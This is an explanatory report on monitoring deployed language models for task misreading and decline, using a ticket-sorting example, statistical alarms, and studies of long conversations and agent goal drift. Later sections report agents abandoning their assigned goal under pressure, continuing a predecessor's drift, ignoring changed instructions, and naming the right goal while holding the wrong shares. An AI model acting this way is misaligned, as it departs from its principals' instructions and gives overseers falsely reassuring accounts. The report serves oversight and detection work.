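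Suppose the ticket sorter normally gets 5% wrong and the operator wants to detect a doubling in the odds of a mistake, to an error rate of about 9.5%. A right label then adds −0.049 and a wrong one adds 0.644. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) gives an alarm limit for surgery with the same settings. With a 5% death rate and a chart designed to detect doubled odds, a limit of 2.9 gives about one false alarm per 1,300 patients. With that limit, a provider that checks 50 tickets a day would get a false alarm about every 26 days.

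Now the sorter starts misreading its task, and every fourth checked ticket comes out wrong. The first three are right, so the chart stays at zero. After that it looks like this:

| Wrong label at checked ticket | Chart before | Chart after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 16 | 1.49 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| 24 | 2.49 | 3.13 |

The alarm goes off at ticket 24. If the error rate had risen to only 9.5%, the alarm would have taken more than a hundred checked tickets on average.

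Without the floor at zero, 1,000 tickets at normal accuracy would take the total to about −14, and when the sorter went wrong, the next 22 mistakes would only bring it back to zero. Steiner and Woodall call this building up credit. They simulated surgeons with a 10% death rate who lost six patients in a row, from the 94th to the 99th. At patient 100, the CUSUM was over its limit in every run, but a chart that lets credit build up was over its limit in only 32% of runs.

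CUSUM still needs enough data to detect a decline, though. Şenol simulated the detectors he used, including CUSUM, on streams that began at an accuracy of 0.8. With a single conversation, they caught a drop within 33 turns at least 80% of the time only if it was about 0.5 or larger. Pooling six conversations lowered this to 0.2, and pooling eighteen to 0.1. The real drops in his data were between 0.1 and 0.3. Hubig and colleagues had the same problem when they simulated small hospitals with seven relevant patients a year. In most runs, care got worse and no alarm went off within the year.

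Settings that work for one model can also fail for another. Şenol tuned a CUSUM monitor on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models, in conversations where accuracy fell only because he made the questions harder. It caught 6 of 18 declines in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. This was partly because the monitor averaged over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes came at turn 34. A version without this delay caught 14 of 18 declines in Llama-3 70B, but raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty never changed.

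### How to know the false-alarm rate

Pooling six conversations worked better, and the CUSUM then detected every type of decline in both models. But Şenol had only two pooled streams without a decline for each model, and one of those four streams raised an alarm. Even a clean record on two streams would have meant very little. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no alarm in *n* quiet streams is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest *f* for which this chance is still at least 5% is

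*f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

After two streams with no declines and no alarms, the upper bound on the monitor's false alarm rate is still 0.78. The bound falls to 0.22 after twelve such streams and below 0.05 after 59. If each stream is a month of operation, 59 streams take almost five years.

Simulation is a more practical way to set the limit. Hubig and colleagues generate 100,000 sequences of outcomes at the normal error rate, run the chart on each without a limit, and record the highest value it reaches. The value that 5% of the sequences exceed is the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate over a sequence of that length. The ticket provider could do this on a laptop in minutes. The limit is only right if the normal error rate is right and real mistakes are as independent as the simulated ones, which may not be true of mistakes involving the fifty customers on the same street.

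### Comparing the same tickets before and after

A fixed set of checked tickets can reveal smaller declines than fresh tickets can. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon developed a test for such sets, adapted from one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It checks whether a model has got worse after engineers make it cheaper to run.

Suppose the provider has 500 frozen tickets, many of them deliberately awkward, and the sorter got 400 right at baseline. It now gets 384 right:

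| | Right now | Wrong now |
|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 370 | 30 |
| Wrong at baseline | 14 | 86 |

The 370 tickets that were right both times and the 86 that were wrong both times have nothing to say about whether the sorter got worse. Only the 44 whose score flipped matter. If the sorter is as good as before, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin, so the question is how often 44 tosses give 30 or more heads:

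*p = Σ C(44, k) / 2⁴⁴, for k from 30 to 44 ≈ 0.011*

The exact one-sided p-value is 1.1%. This is the chance of a result at least this bad if nothing has got worse, so it is decent evidence of a decline.

Someone who had only the two totals would compare 80% with 76.8% as if they came from two separate batches of 500 tickets. The p-value would then be about 0.11, and most people would attribute the difference to chance. This unpaired calculation gives the difference a standard error of 2.6 points, against 1.3 for the paired calculation, because it allows for one batch having harder tickets, even though both totals come from the same 500 tickets.

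How much pairing helps depends on the numbers. Had the sorter started at 95% instead of 80%, with the same 44 flips, the unpaired p-value would have been about 0.02 and the operator would have noticed either way. In 40 comparisons between real models, Kotawala found that the paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer cases. To plan a test set, an operator can use

*n ≈ (z₁₋α + zβ)² · (s − δ²) / δ²*

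where *s* is the share of tickets that flip. For the example, with 8.8% flips and a drop of 3.2 points, this gives about 525 tickets for an 80% chance of detection. The exact test does slightly worse than the formula predicts, by around 3 or 4 percentage points in Kotawala's simulations with 500 cases.

Running the same 500 tickets ten times still gives only 500 cases. Kübler and colleagues point out that if each run gives the same flips, treating the repeats as independent can make the p-value arbitrarily small without adding evidence. They recommend averaging the runs for each case and using a version of the test for scores between 0 and 1. Running the test every morning also brings back the problem of repeated looks, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

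### What the test found in real models

Kübler and colleagues ran their test on several open models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They first tried changes that in theory make no difference, such as rerunning the same command or using other hardware. Rounding in the arithmetic still flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores, but about as many improved as got worse, and the test detected no decline.

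They then ran the models at lower numerical precision. Two versions of Llama-3.1 8B show why counting flips is not enough:

| Version | Newly wrong | Newly right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights and calculations in 8 bits | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 |
| Attention and its stored data in 8 bits | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.00002 |

Both versions changed about 9% of the scores. The first was as good as the original, while the second was 0.8 points less accurate. An alarm set to go off when 5% of scores changed would have flagged both versions, even though the first was no worse. An alarm set for a 2-point drop in accuracy would have missed the second version's decline.

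The smallest drop they report detecting is 0.3 points, in Llama-3.3 70B, where 453 answers out of 20,282 became wrong and 395 became right. Their claim that the tests can confidently attribute a drop of this size to a real decline seems too strong. The p-value was 0.025 when they pooled all the benchmarks, but 0.076 when they combined the benchmarks' separate p-values using Fisher's method. They count a model as worse if any of three such tests gives a p-value below 0.05. That rule guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. So the 0.3-point drop is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the 0.8-point drop. Detecting it also took more than 20,000 checked cases, which few companies have for a ticket sorter.

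Since only flips matter, Kübler and colleagues advise removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran the unmodified 8B model ten times on the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions whose score never changed. Removing these questions cut the benchmark to just over half its length but kept 86% of the flips caused by one low-precision version and 89% of those caused by another.

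This advice is sensible for rounding errors, which mostly change answers that were already close, but it could make misreadings much harder to detect. A sorter that reads its task correctly marks the polite ticket from the office with no connection as urgent every time, so ten noisy runs would show no flips and the operator would discard the ticket. Yet that ticket can reveal a misreading, because its label flips as soon as the sorter starts going by tone. An operator worried about misreading should keep such tickets however stable they look.

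### A decline without a cause

Accuracy fell from 57% to 18% in one of the low-precision versions of Llama-3.3 70B, a drop large enough to notice without statistics. Kübler and colleagues concluded that the serving software probably had a bug, because the drop was much less severe when they loaded the same model in a different program. Someone who saw only the first result would probably have blamed the lower precision.

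The ticket sorter's p-value of 0.011 doesn't show whether the decline came from a misreading, inability, unwillingness, or, if the provider has relabelled the frozen tickets, a changed requirement. A high p-value wouldn't show that the sorter still reads its task the same way. If it got 30 tickets wrong that it used to get right, and another 30 right that it used to get wrong, the test would show no decline, though the sorter might be following a noticeably different rule.

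The operator can at least read the 30 newly missorted tickets. If most are calm reports of a dead connection, the sorter has probably changed its rule. If most are long tickets that mention the outage near the end, it may still have the right rule but fail to apply it.

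## Experiments on models losing their task over long work

Many deployed models do long jobs, such as keeping a stock ledger or managing a portfolio, unlike a ticket sorter, which starts afresh with each ticket. Several research groups have simulated such jobs with a program that contains the right answers, so they can see when a model goes wrong and what its output looks like at that point.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

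People often explain what they want over several messages. To measure how this affects models, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and needs 60. The first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, then writes separate messages giving the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will give three hours instead of the correct five.

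Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering six kinds of task. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. Models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in one message, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. The set-up also gave models one advantage. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so a model that guessed after every message had several tries.

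Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) were only 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could still do most of the tasks, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went. They attribute much of this to models answering early, filling the gaps with assumptions and later failing to drop them. A model that keeps assuming that snowballs don't melt, for example, would be misreading the task, because it is solving a different problem from the one the user set. The scores don't separate such misreadings from arithmetic errors.

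Restating the task only partly restored GPT-4o's performance. Its score rose from 59 to 77 when the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating every piece of the task in one message, but it scored 91 when given the same list without the earlier conversation. The last message contained the complete instructions, so the earlier exchange must still have lowered its score.

Most of the models in that study are now old. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of its tasks and ran them on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. They also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then drops it. In one example, a customer is buying 4 bags for $300 in total, asks about buying 2 instead, and decides to stay with 4. Accuracy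 was 47.4% when the user suggested a change and dropped it, and 51.0% when the user instead made two harmless clarifications at the same point.

Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that a model got right without the rejected suggestion and wrong with it. The rejected content appeared in 60% of these wrong answers. A model that replies "$150" has done the sum correctly for an order that the customer turned down, so this is one of the clearest examples of misreading in these experiments. Accuracy fell further with repetition. In four models, four rounds of suggesting and rejecting a change lowered it by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification. The internet provider could cause the same error if it asked its sorter halfway through the day's queue whether billing complaints should count as urgent, then decided that they shouldn't.

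The overall gap between 91.7% and 55.4% is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on programming tasks, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Llama-3.1 8B was the weakest of the eight models on single-message programming, mathematics and database tasks, yet it scored highest in conversation on tasks that required calls to software tools, with 56% compared with GPT-5.6 Luna's 41%. It seems unlikely that the small model is better at following a conversation. Something about the set-up, perhaps what the benchmark expects the final reply to contain, probably accounts for part of the gap. The comparison between rejected suggestions and clarifications is more trustworthy because any such effect applies to both.

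### What a model's own replies do

When a task is given in pieces over several turns, the model has to deal with both scattered information and its own earlier replies. Şenol separated the effects of these two factors using 48 of Laban and Hayashi's mathematics problems. At each turn, one version of the model saw the whole conversation, and another saw only the user's messages so far. Both had the same information about the problem.

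| Model | Solved with its own replies in view | Solved with only the user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. Mistral-7B often failed by still requesting more information at the last turn, when it already had everything it needed. When its earlier requests were not in its context, it tended to answer.

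This suggested a warning signal that doesn't require the right answer. At each turn before the last, Şenol recorded whether each version tried to answer. Let *F* be 1 if the version without its own replies tries to answer at a given turn and 0 if it asks for more, and let *D* be the same for the version with the full conversation. His *readiness gap* is the average over those turns of

*max(F − D, 0)*

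If there are five such turns and the full-conversation version holds back on one where the other version answers, the gap is 0.2. Şenol tested whether the gap could predict failures, meaning cases where the full-conversation version was still waiting at the end while the other answered. The gap ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

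That is a weak predictor, and it didn't work as an early warning. The gap at the last turn before the end did slightly better by itself (67%), and adding the earlier turns didn't improve it, so the measure picked up models that had already fallen behind. It also compares only whether the two versions answer. Comparing the answers themselves, as an operator does with a *fresh re-query*, might work better, but Şenol left that for later work.

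### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

A conversation of at most nine messages is still short. For his second study, Şenol wrote a benchmark of 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. Each turn reports events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asks about the current state. A program computes the correct answer.

Questions about a long history could simply be harder, so he controlled for difficulty. He first tested each model on single questions and chose difficulty levels it handled reasonably well but not perfectly. Some dialogues then stayed at the same level throughout. Each model did 30 dialogues in two versions. In one, it saw the whole transcript. In the other, it saw only the new message and the program's exact summary of the current state.

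| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

When given the transcript, all three models had very low accuracy after twenty turns. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because in the dialogues that stayed easy, accuracy from turn 21 onwards was between 0.10 and 0.14 with the transcript and between 0.82 and 0.86 with the summary. The summary shortens the input, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a correct starting point, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes to the improvement. The summaries were also always correct, so a company that has the model write its own should expect a smaller improvement.

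Another limitation is that all three models are well behind the current frontier, and the tasks are arithmetical. Şenol tried a stronger open model, Gemma 4 31B, but couldn't use it because it got too many questions right even at the hardest levels he had prepared. A frontier model might keep the same ledger correctly for far more than twenty turns.

Some evidence suggests that newer models also perform worse on long work. Kutomanov summarises a test called Switch-SWE, in which models switch between unfinished programming tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 49% of the tasks without switching and 43% with it, while Kimi K3 fell from 48% to 34.5%. These drops are much smaller than Şenol's. The two models' scores without switching were nearly equal, so they didn't indicate that one model would drop more than the other.

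### How one wrong number persists

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored each part of a long task separately to see which part fails. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag a duplicate instead.

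The count was perfect in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. With a block of irrelevant text in front of every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The model still copied codes and added numbers about as well, with errors in 0.6% of steps compared with 0.8% before, so checking only those parts of each line would not have revealed the counting errors.

In a further test, Serval left out the irrelevant text and changed one line of the model's own output, raising the count by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false count and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When he put the true count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The model seems to have calculated each count from the last one it had written, which works only if that count is right.

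Reminders worked only if they had the right content and came often enough. In 200-step runs with the irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with no reminder, in 19 with neutral filler as long as the reminder, and in none when the exact count appeared before every record. Serval also tried a single reminder after the first mistake. Of the 15 runs that needed it, 8 then stayed correct for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again.

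Many operators would instead repeat the instructions before every input. When Serval did this, the model made a mistake about duplicates within the first 25 steps of every run, though it had made none that early without the repetition. He had only eight such runs on his main machine, and treats the result as an observation rather than a tested effect. The experiment also used only one model family, a compressed version of the model and a trivial counter. Still, the result gives operators who add reminders to a prompt a reason to check that they help.

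### Why the quality scores didn't fall

Şenol also tested whether scores that don't need the right answer would have revealed the collapse. He used three:

- **Consistency** is how often the model gives the same answer when it replies several times from the same context. It is the share of pairs of answers that agree.
- **Stability** is how similar the reasoning in those repeated replies is. A program compares their wording using embeddings.
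- **Coherence** is how rarely a reply contradicts itself. A separate language model estimates the probability that each step of the reasoning contradicts the previous one, and the score is 1 minus the average.

Suppose a warehouse holds 40 crates, but the model wrote "35" a few turns ago. Now 10 crates leave, so 30 remain. Asked three times how many are left, the model replies each time that there were 35, that 10 have gone, and that 25 remain. The three wrong answers agree, so consistency is 1. Their wording is nearly the same, so stability is close to 1. No step contradicts the one before, so coherence should also be high.

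The averages for GPT-4o-mini, the only model for which Şenol had all the repeated replies, show roughly this pattern:

| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Consistency fell, but too late to be much use as a warning. It rose between turns 6 and 15, while accuracy halved. Coherence was already mediocre when the model was getting most answers right, so a score of 0.47 would not have stood out as a sign of trouble. Stability improved, perhaps because the model has more of its own text to imitate as the transcript grows, which would make its replies more alike whether or not they are right.

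Accuracy also began to fall within the first few turns, which left no healthy period to use as a baseline. A monitor that used the first twenty turns to learn what was normal would have been learning from a model that was already failing. Şenol avoided this problem by using the state-summary dialogues, where accuracy fell only when he made the questions harder. An alarm based on coherence went off in 11 of 18 such dialogues for one model and 16 of 18 for another, but it also went off in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 dialogues, respectively, in which nothing changed. The bound on detectable drops also implies that a single conversation contains too few cases for a reliable alarm.

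### Signals from inside the model

A paper from May 2026 seems to contradict all this. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, report that three signals from inside a model track its failures closely. They combine them into a *Fatigue Index*, which they compute for every token the model writes:

*FI = 0.40 · (1 − A) + 0.35 · E + 0.25 · D*

*A* is the share of the model's attention that goes to the opening part of the prompt. (Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.) *E* is a penalty for entropy outside the range of 3.8 to 5.0, which Marwah and colleagues consider healthy. *D* measures how far the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the text internally, has moved since the end of the prompt. *E* and *D* both run from 0 to 1.

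For example, a model might give 10% of its attention to the prompt, have an entropy of 3.0, and have a hidden state that has moved half the maximum distance. Its entropy penalty is then (3.8 − 3.0)/3.8 = 0.21, and its index is 0.36 + 0.07 + 0.13 = 0.56.

Marwah and colleagues computed the index for 27,405 outputs, mostly from OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022. The index's correlation with failure was between 0.82 and 0.86 on three datasets. On one of them, the index ranked a badly failing output above another output 98% of the time. These results are far better than any of Şenol's.

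However, "failure" here means repetition. The outputs were at most 120 tokens long, and the index predicted how much of the text consisted of phrases the model had already written. Marwah and colleagues say that the index doesn't cover factual errors, or departures from instructions that don't show up as repetition. Şenol's models failed differently. They wrote orderly replies with a wrong total, and nothing in his results suggests that they got stuck repeating phrases. Both results can hold because signals from inside a model can reveal that its text is becoming repetitive, even if scores based on its text fail to reveal that it has lost track of the stock.

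Internal signals might still have detected Şenol's collapse, since he didn't collect token probabilities or test such signals, but the Fatigue Index results aren't encouraging. Entropy alone ranked the outputs correctly 95% of the time, but low entropy partly reflects repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The attention signal, which should be the most relevant to losing a task, ranked them correctly only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. It also depends on length. With a prompt of 1,446 tokens, attention to the opening was close to zero from the start, so in a long dialogue the attention part of the index would be near its maximum even if every answer were right.

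The index was also a poor early warning, since its correlation with repetition was only about 0.4 over the first 20 tokens. Like the D3M monitor, it requires access to the model's internals.

### Agents that pick up the wrong goal

An agent working towards a goal can go wrong more gradually than one keeping a ledger, where each turn has one right answer. When an agent moves away from the goal in its instructions, this is usually called *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the model a goal, such as keeping the emissions of the companies in the portfolio low. As the quarters pass, the model receives emails and news that give it reasons to act against that goal, such as complaints from pension trustees about poor returns. None of these messages contains an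 instruction to change the goal.

The drift score compares each run with one without such pressure. If a model puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt merely stated that the goal was profit. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

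That wasn't enough in another version, where the model had to pursue profit for a while and then return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. The models were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, so the model was probably not just forgetting an instruction that was a long way back. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that models continue whatever pattern their earlier actions set. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations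 were not statistically significant.

Newer models are much harder to divert from their goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had models run the fund for 30 quarters under pressure, and every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal apart from minor fluctuations. They then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them run the fund for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with written reasoning switched on, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version where GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal.

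This matters to a company that upgrades its model in the middle of a job. Suppose the ticket sorter has spent the morning mistakenly labelling tickets by tone, and the provider switches to a better model at noon but keeps the conversation. The new model may pass every test in a fresh context and still continue the old model's mistakes.

A model may keep pursuing its old goal even after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had models seek profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning, consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately.

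The effect depends on the setting, however. When the job was to order patients in a simulated emergency room, with insured patients first, almost all the models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's transcript. The experiments were small, with ten runs each for the fund and five for the emergency room. The takeover under pressure also used a single GPT-4o-mini transcript, and another might have been easier or harder to resist.

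Asking an agent about its goal may be less informative now than it was with older models. At the end of each run in their hardest setting, Arike and colleagues asked the model to state its goal, and the models that drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong one. But several of the models Menon and colleagues tested could identify the right goal while still holding the wrong shares, so their answers would have falsely reassured an operator.

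### Which of these losses are misreadings?

A model that loses its place or gets a sum wrong isn't misreading its task. Kutomanov's copying experiment, in which models reproduce a meaningless text and replace certain words, gives a way to separate these errors. He lines up each answer with the correct text and counts three things. *S* is the share of words that keep their place, which falls when the model skips or repeats a passage. *H* is the share of required replacements that are right, among words still in place. *F* is how often the model makes a stray change, by inserting a replacement word where no rule called for one. If the rules apply to a share *π* of the words, the share of the text that comes out right is

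*S · [π · H + (1 − π) · (1 − F)]*

For GPT-4o mini, *S* was 0.668, *H* was 0.946 and *F* was 0.0066. If one word in ten needs replacing, the formula gives 66% correct. With perfect replacements (*H* = 1) and no stray changes (*F* = 0), it would give 66.8%, so nearly all the errors come from the model losing its place. Under Kutomanov's earlier measure, at most 16% of failures were wrong replacements in the right place.

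A model that loses its place is unable to do the task rather than misreading it. The same is usually true when it makes a wrong replacement, although in 14% of these cases it had applied a different rule from the list. Stray changes are more likely slips than misreading, even though they look most like misreading because the model uses a rule more widely than it should. They affected fewer than 1 in 100 of the words that should have stayed the same, whereas a model that had adopted a broader rule would make the same change wherever that rule applied. The text consisted of random words, so there was little in it to misinterpret. The experiment shows how closely inability can resemble disobedience, but it can't show how often a ticket sorter misreads its task.

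The ledger errors in Şenol's and Serval's experiments are mostly like losing one's place, in that the model does the right calculation from the wrong number. Supplying the correct number is enough to fix the error, but rewording the instructions probably wouldn't be. The model could also be described as following the rule "continue from my last answer" instead of "count what is in the warehouse", though the two rules give the same result as long as the last answer was right.

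Only some goal drift is misreading. An agent that buys the wrong shares and names the wrong goal fits the definition well. An agent that names the right goal but fails to sell its old shares may be unable to carry out the plan, or its instructions may have been unclear. GPT-5-mini, for instance, drifted when the prompt left out the fact that the budget included shares the fund already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt included it. An agent that gives in to the pension trustees may understand its goal but have been persuaded by them.

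Sometimes a model keeps following some of its instructions but not others. Kutomanov describes a study by Gamage of an agent whose system prompt contained both requirements and prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 respected 73% of the prohibitions at the fifth turn of a dialogue but only 33% by the sixteenth, while it carried out the required actions 100% of the time throughout. An operator who checked only the required actions would have found no failures. Similarly, the ticket sorter would still label every ticket but might stop following an instruction such as "do not mark billing complaints urgent".

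## Tests that show which reading of the task a model is using

An operator who suspects that the ticket sorter is going by tone can test it with tickets chosen so that its answers depend on which rule it follows, without waiting for customers to send some.

### Building a set of discriminating tickets

The operator starts by writing down the two rules the model might be using, "the sender has lost service" and "the sender sounds upset". The rules give different answers only for calm customers without service and upset customers whose service works, so the operator writes 20 tickets of each kind.

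A set with only one of the two would be easy to pass by accident. A sorter that marked everything urgent would get all the calm outages right, and a sorter that marked everything normal would get all the angry letters right. It is also worth adding a few tickets on which the rules agree, because the full grid can distinguish more than two readings:

| Rule the sorter follows | Calm, no service | Upset, no service | Calm, service works | Upset, service works |
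|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost service | urgent | urgent | normal | normal |
| Sounds upset | normal | urgent | normal | urgent |
| Either one is enough | urgent | urgent | normal | urgent |
| Both are necessary | normal | urgent | normal | normal |

Other features should vary within each column. If every upset customer with working service is complaining about a bill, a sorter that treats billing complaints as urgent will appear to go by tone. A colleague should also label the tickets without seeing the operator's labels. The operator should drop any ticket the two people label differently, because a "mistake" by the sorter on that ticket would mean little.

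Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, used ambiguous examples to study how models infer a task. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, so if its label is X, either feature could be the reason. An operator trying to infer a sorting model's rule from its labels has the same problem. The researchers compared models and people with an ideal learner, which guesses at random until the examples rule out one feature and makes no mistakes after that. The best models of the time beat the human participants but fell well short of the ideal learner.

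### Why 40 of these tickets beat 1,000 ordinary ones

Suppose the sorter applies its rule correctly 95% of the time, whichever rule that is. It then marks a calm outage urgent with probability 0.95 if it follows the intended rule and 0.05 if it follows the upset rule. One "urgent" label on such a ticket multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by

*0.95 / 0.05 = 19*

On a ticket where the rules agree, the factor is 1.

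In the earlier example, 240 of the day's 1,000 tickets were discriminating, so even random checks would have exposed a complete switch. Now take a quieter month in which only 2% are. The expected numbers of mistakes are:

| Checked tickets | Intended rule | Upset rule | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary | 50 | 68 | 6.9 |
| 40 discriminating | 2 | 38 | 1.4 |

If the operator sets the threshold halfway between the two totals, the ordinary tickets indicate the wrong rule about one time in ten, compared with less than one time in a billion for the 40 discriminating tickets. A sorter that follows the right rule but has become less accurate could also make 68 mistakes on ordinary tickets. The operator could get a better result by picking out the 20 discriminating tickets among the 1,000, but that would mean checking 25 times as many tickets as in the written set to get half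 as many useful cases.

Five discriminating tickets would usually be enough to detect a complete switch, and the other 35 help detect partial ones. A sorter that sorts by tone a quarter of the time would get about 11 of the 40 wrong instead of 2, but it would make only about 5 more mistakes than usual on 1,000 ordinary tickets.

The set doesn't measure how much harm the misreading does. A sorter that fails 38 of the 40 tickets is following the wrong rule, but in the quiet month it mislabels only about 2% more of its real tickets than before. The operator still needs a random sample to estimate the harm.

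### Changing one detail of a ticket

Instead of writing tickets from scratch, the operator can change an existing one and see whether the label changes. The idea comes from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted it for language software in a method called CheckList. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains, the method has three types of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a collection of simple examples of one behaviour.
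- An **invariance test** changes an input in a way that should leave the label alone.
- A **directional expectation test** changes an input in a way that should alter the label in a known direction.

The team behind a commercial sentiment-analysis model found new bugs with CheckList, even though they had already tested the model extensively. In another study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

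For the ticket sorter, an invariance test might turn "Good morning, our office has had no connection since seven" into "Our office has had NO connection since seven, this is unacceptable!" The label should stay "urgent". A directional test might add "but it's working again now" to the polite version, which should change the label to "normal". A sorter that follows the upset rule fails both tests, because its label depends on the tone rather than the facts. Both kinds of test are needed, because a sorter that marks everything urgent passes every invariance test.

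Invariance tests are practical because nobody has to know the correct label. The operator can take 500 live tickets, have a program rewrite each in a different tone, and count how many labels change. Some labels may change even when the sorter gets the same ticket twice, so the operator also needs to rerun the original tickets and count those changes for comparison. If 2% of labels change on a plain rerun and 30% change with the tone, the sorter is using tone. Somebody should read a sample of the rewrites, though, because a program that makes a ticket angrier may also make the outage sound worse.

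*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) combines such changes into a stricter measure. A *contrast set* is a group of correctly labeled inputs that are all close to one original input. A model is *consistent* on the set only if it gets every input right. The paper argues that consistency on expert-written sets should show whether a model's predictions match the task definition much better than a random selection of inputs does.

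Four tickets like those above show why: a polite and an angry report of an outage, and a polite and an angry message in which service is back. A sorter that follows the upset rule gets two of the four right, so across many such sets it would have 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. A sorter that follows the intended rule but makes independent mistakes on 5% of tickets would be consistent, meaning it gets all four right, on 81% of the sets.

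### Asking again without the conversation

To detect a misreading that develops during a long conversation, the operator can use a *fresh re-query*, which means sending the same question again without the earlier conversation and comparing the two answers. If the sorter works through its queue in one conversation, the operator can resend every twentieth ticket in a new one. If the labels disagree on 2% of tickets from early in the queue but 15% of later ones, the accumulated conversation is probably affecting the labels, and the operator can read the tickets on which they disagree.

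Şenol had models attempt mathematics problems with and without their own earlier replies in view. He didn't test comparing the two answers as an alarm, but his results allow a rough estimate of how well it would work. When only one answer is right, the two must differ, so a comparison would reveal the problem. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout together, this would have caught at least 18 of the 22 failures, with false alarms on 3 of the 74 successes.

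That is much better than his readiness gap's result, but the comparison can't be made until the final answer arrives, so it gives no early warning. It would also have worked badly for Mistral-7B. That model failed 45 times with its own replies in view, and starting fresh gave the right answer in only 16 of those cases. A re-query is most useful when the model can do the task well from a clean start.

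The wording of the fresh question also matters. Chen and colleagues found that, even within a single message, including a change that the user suggests and then rejects lowered accuracy by 7.5 points compared with simply stating the task. An operator should therefore send only the current task and the facts it depends on.

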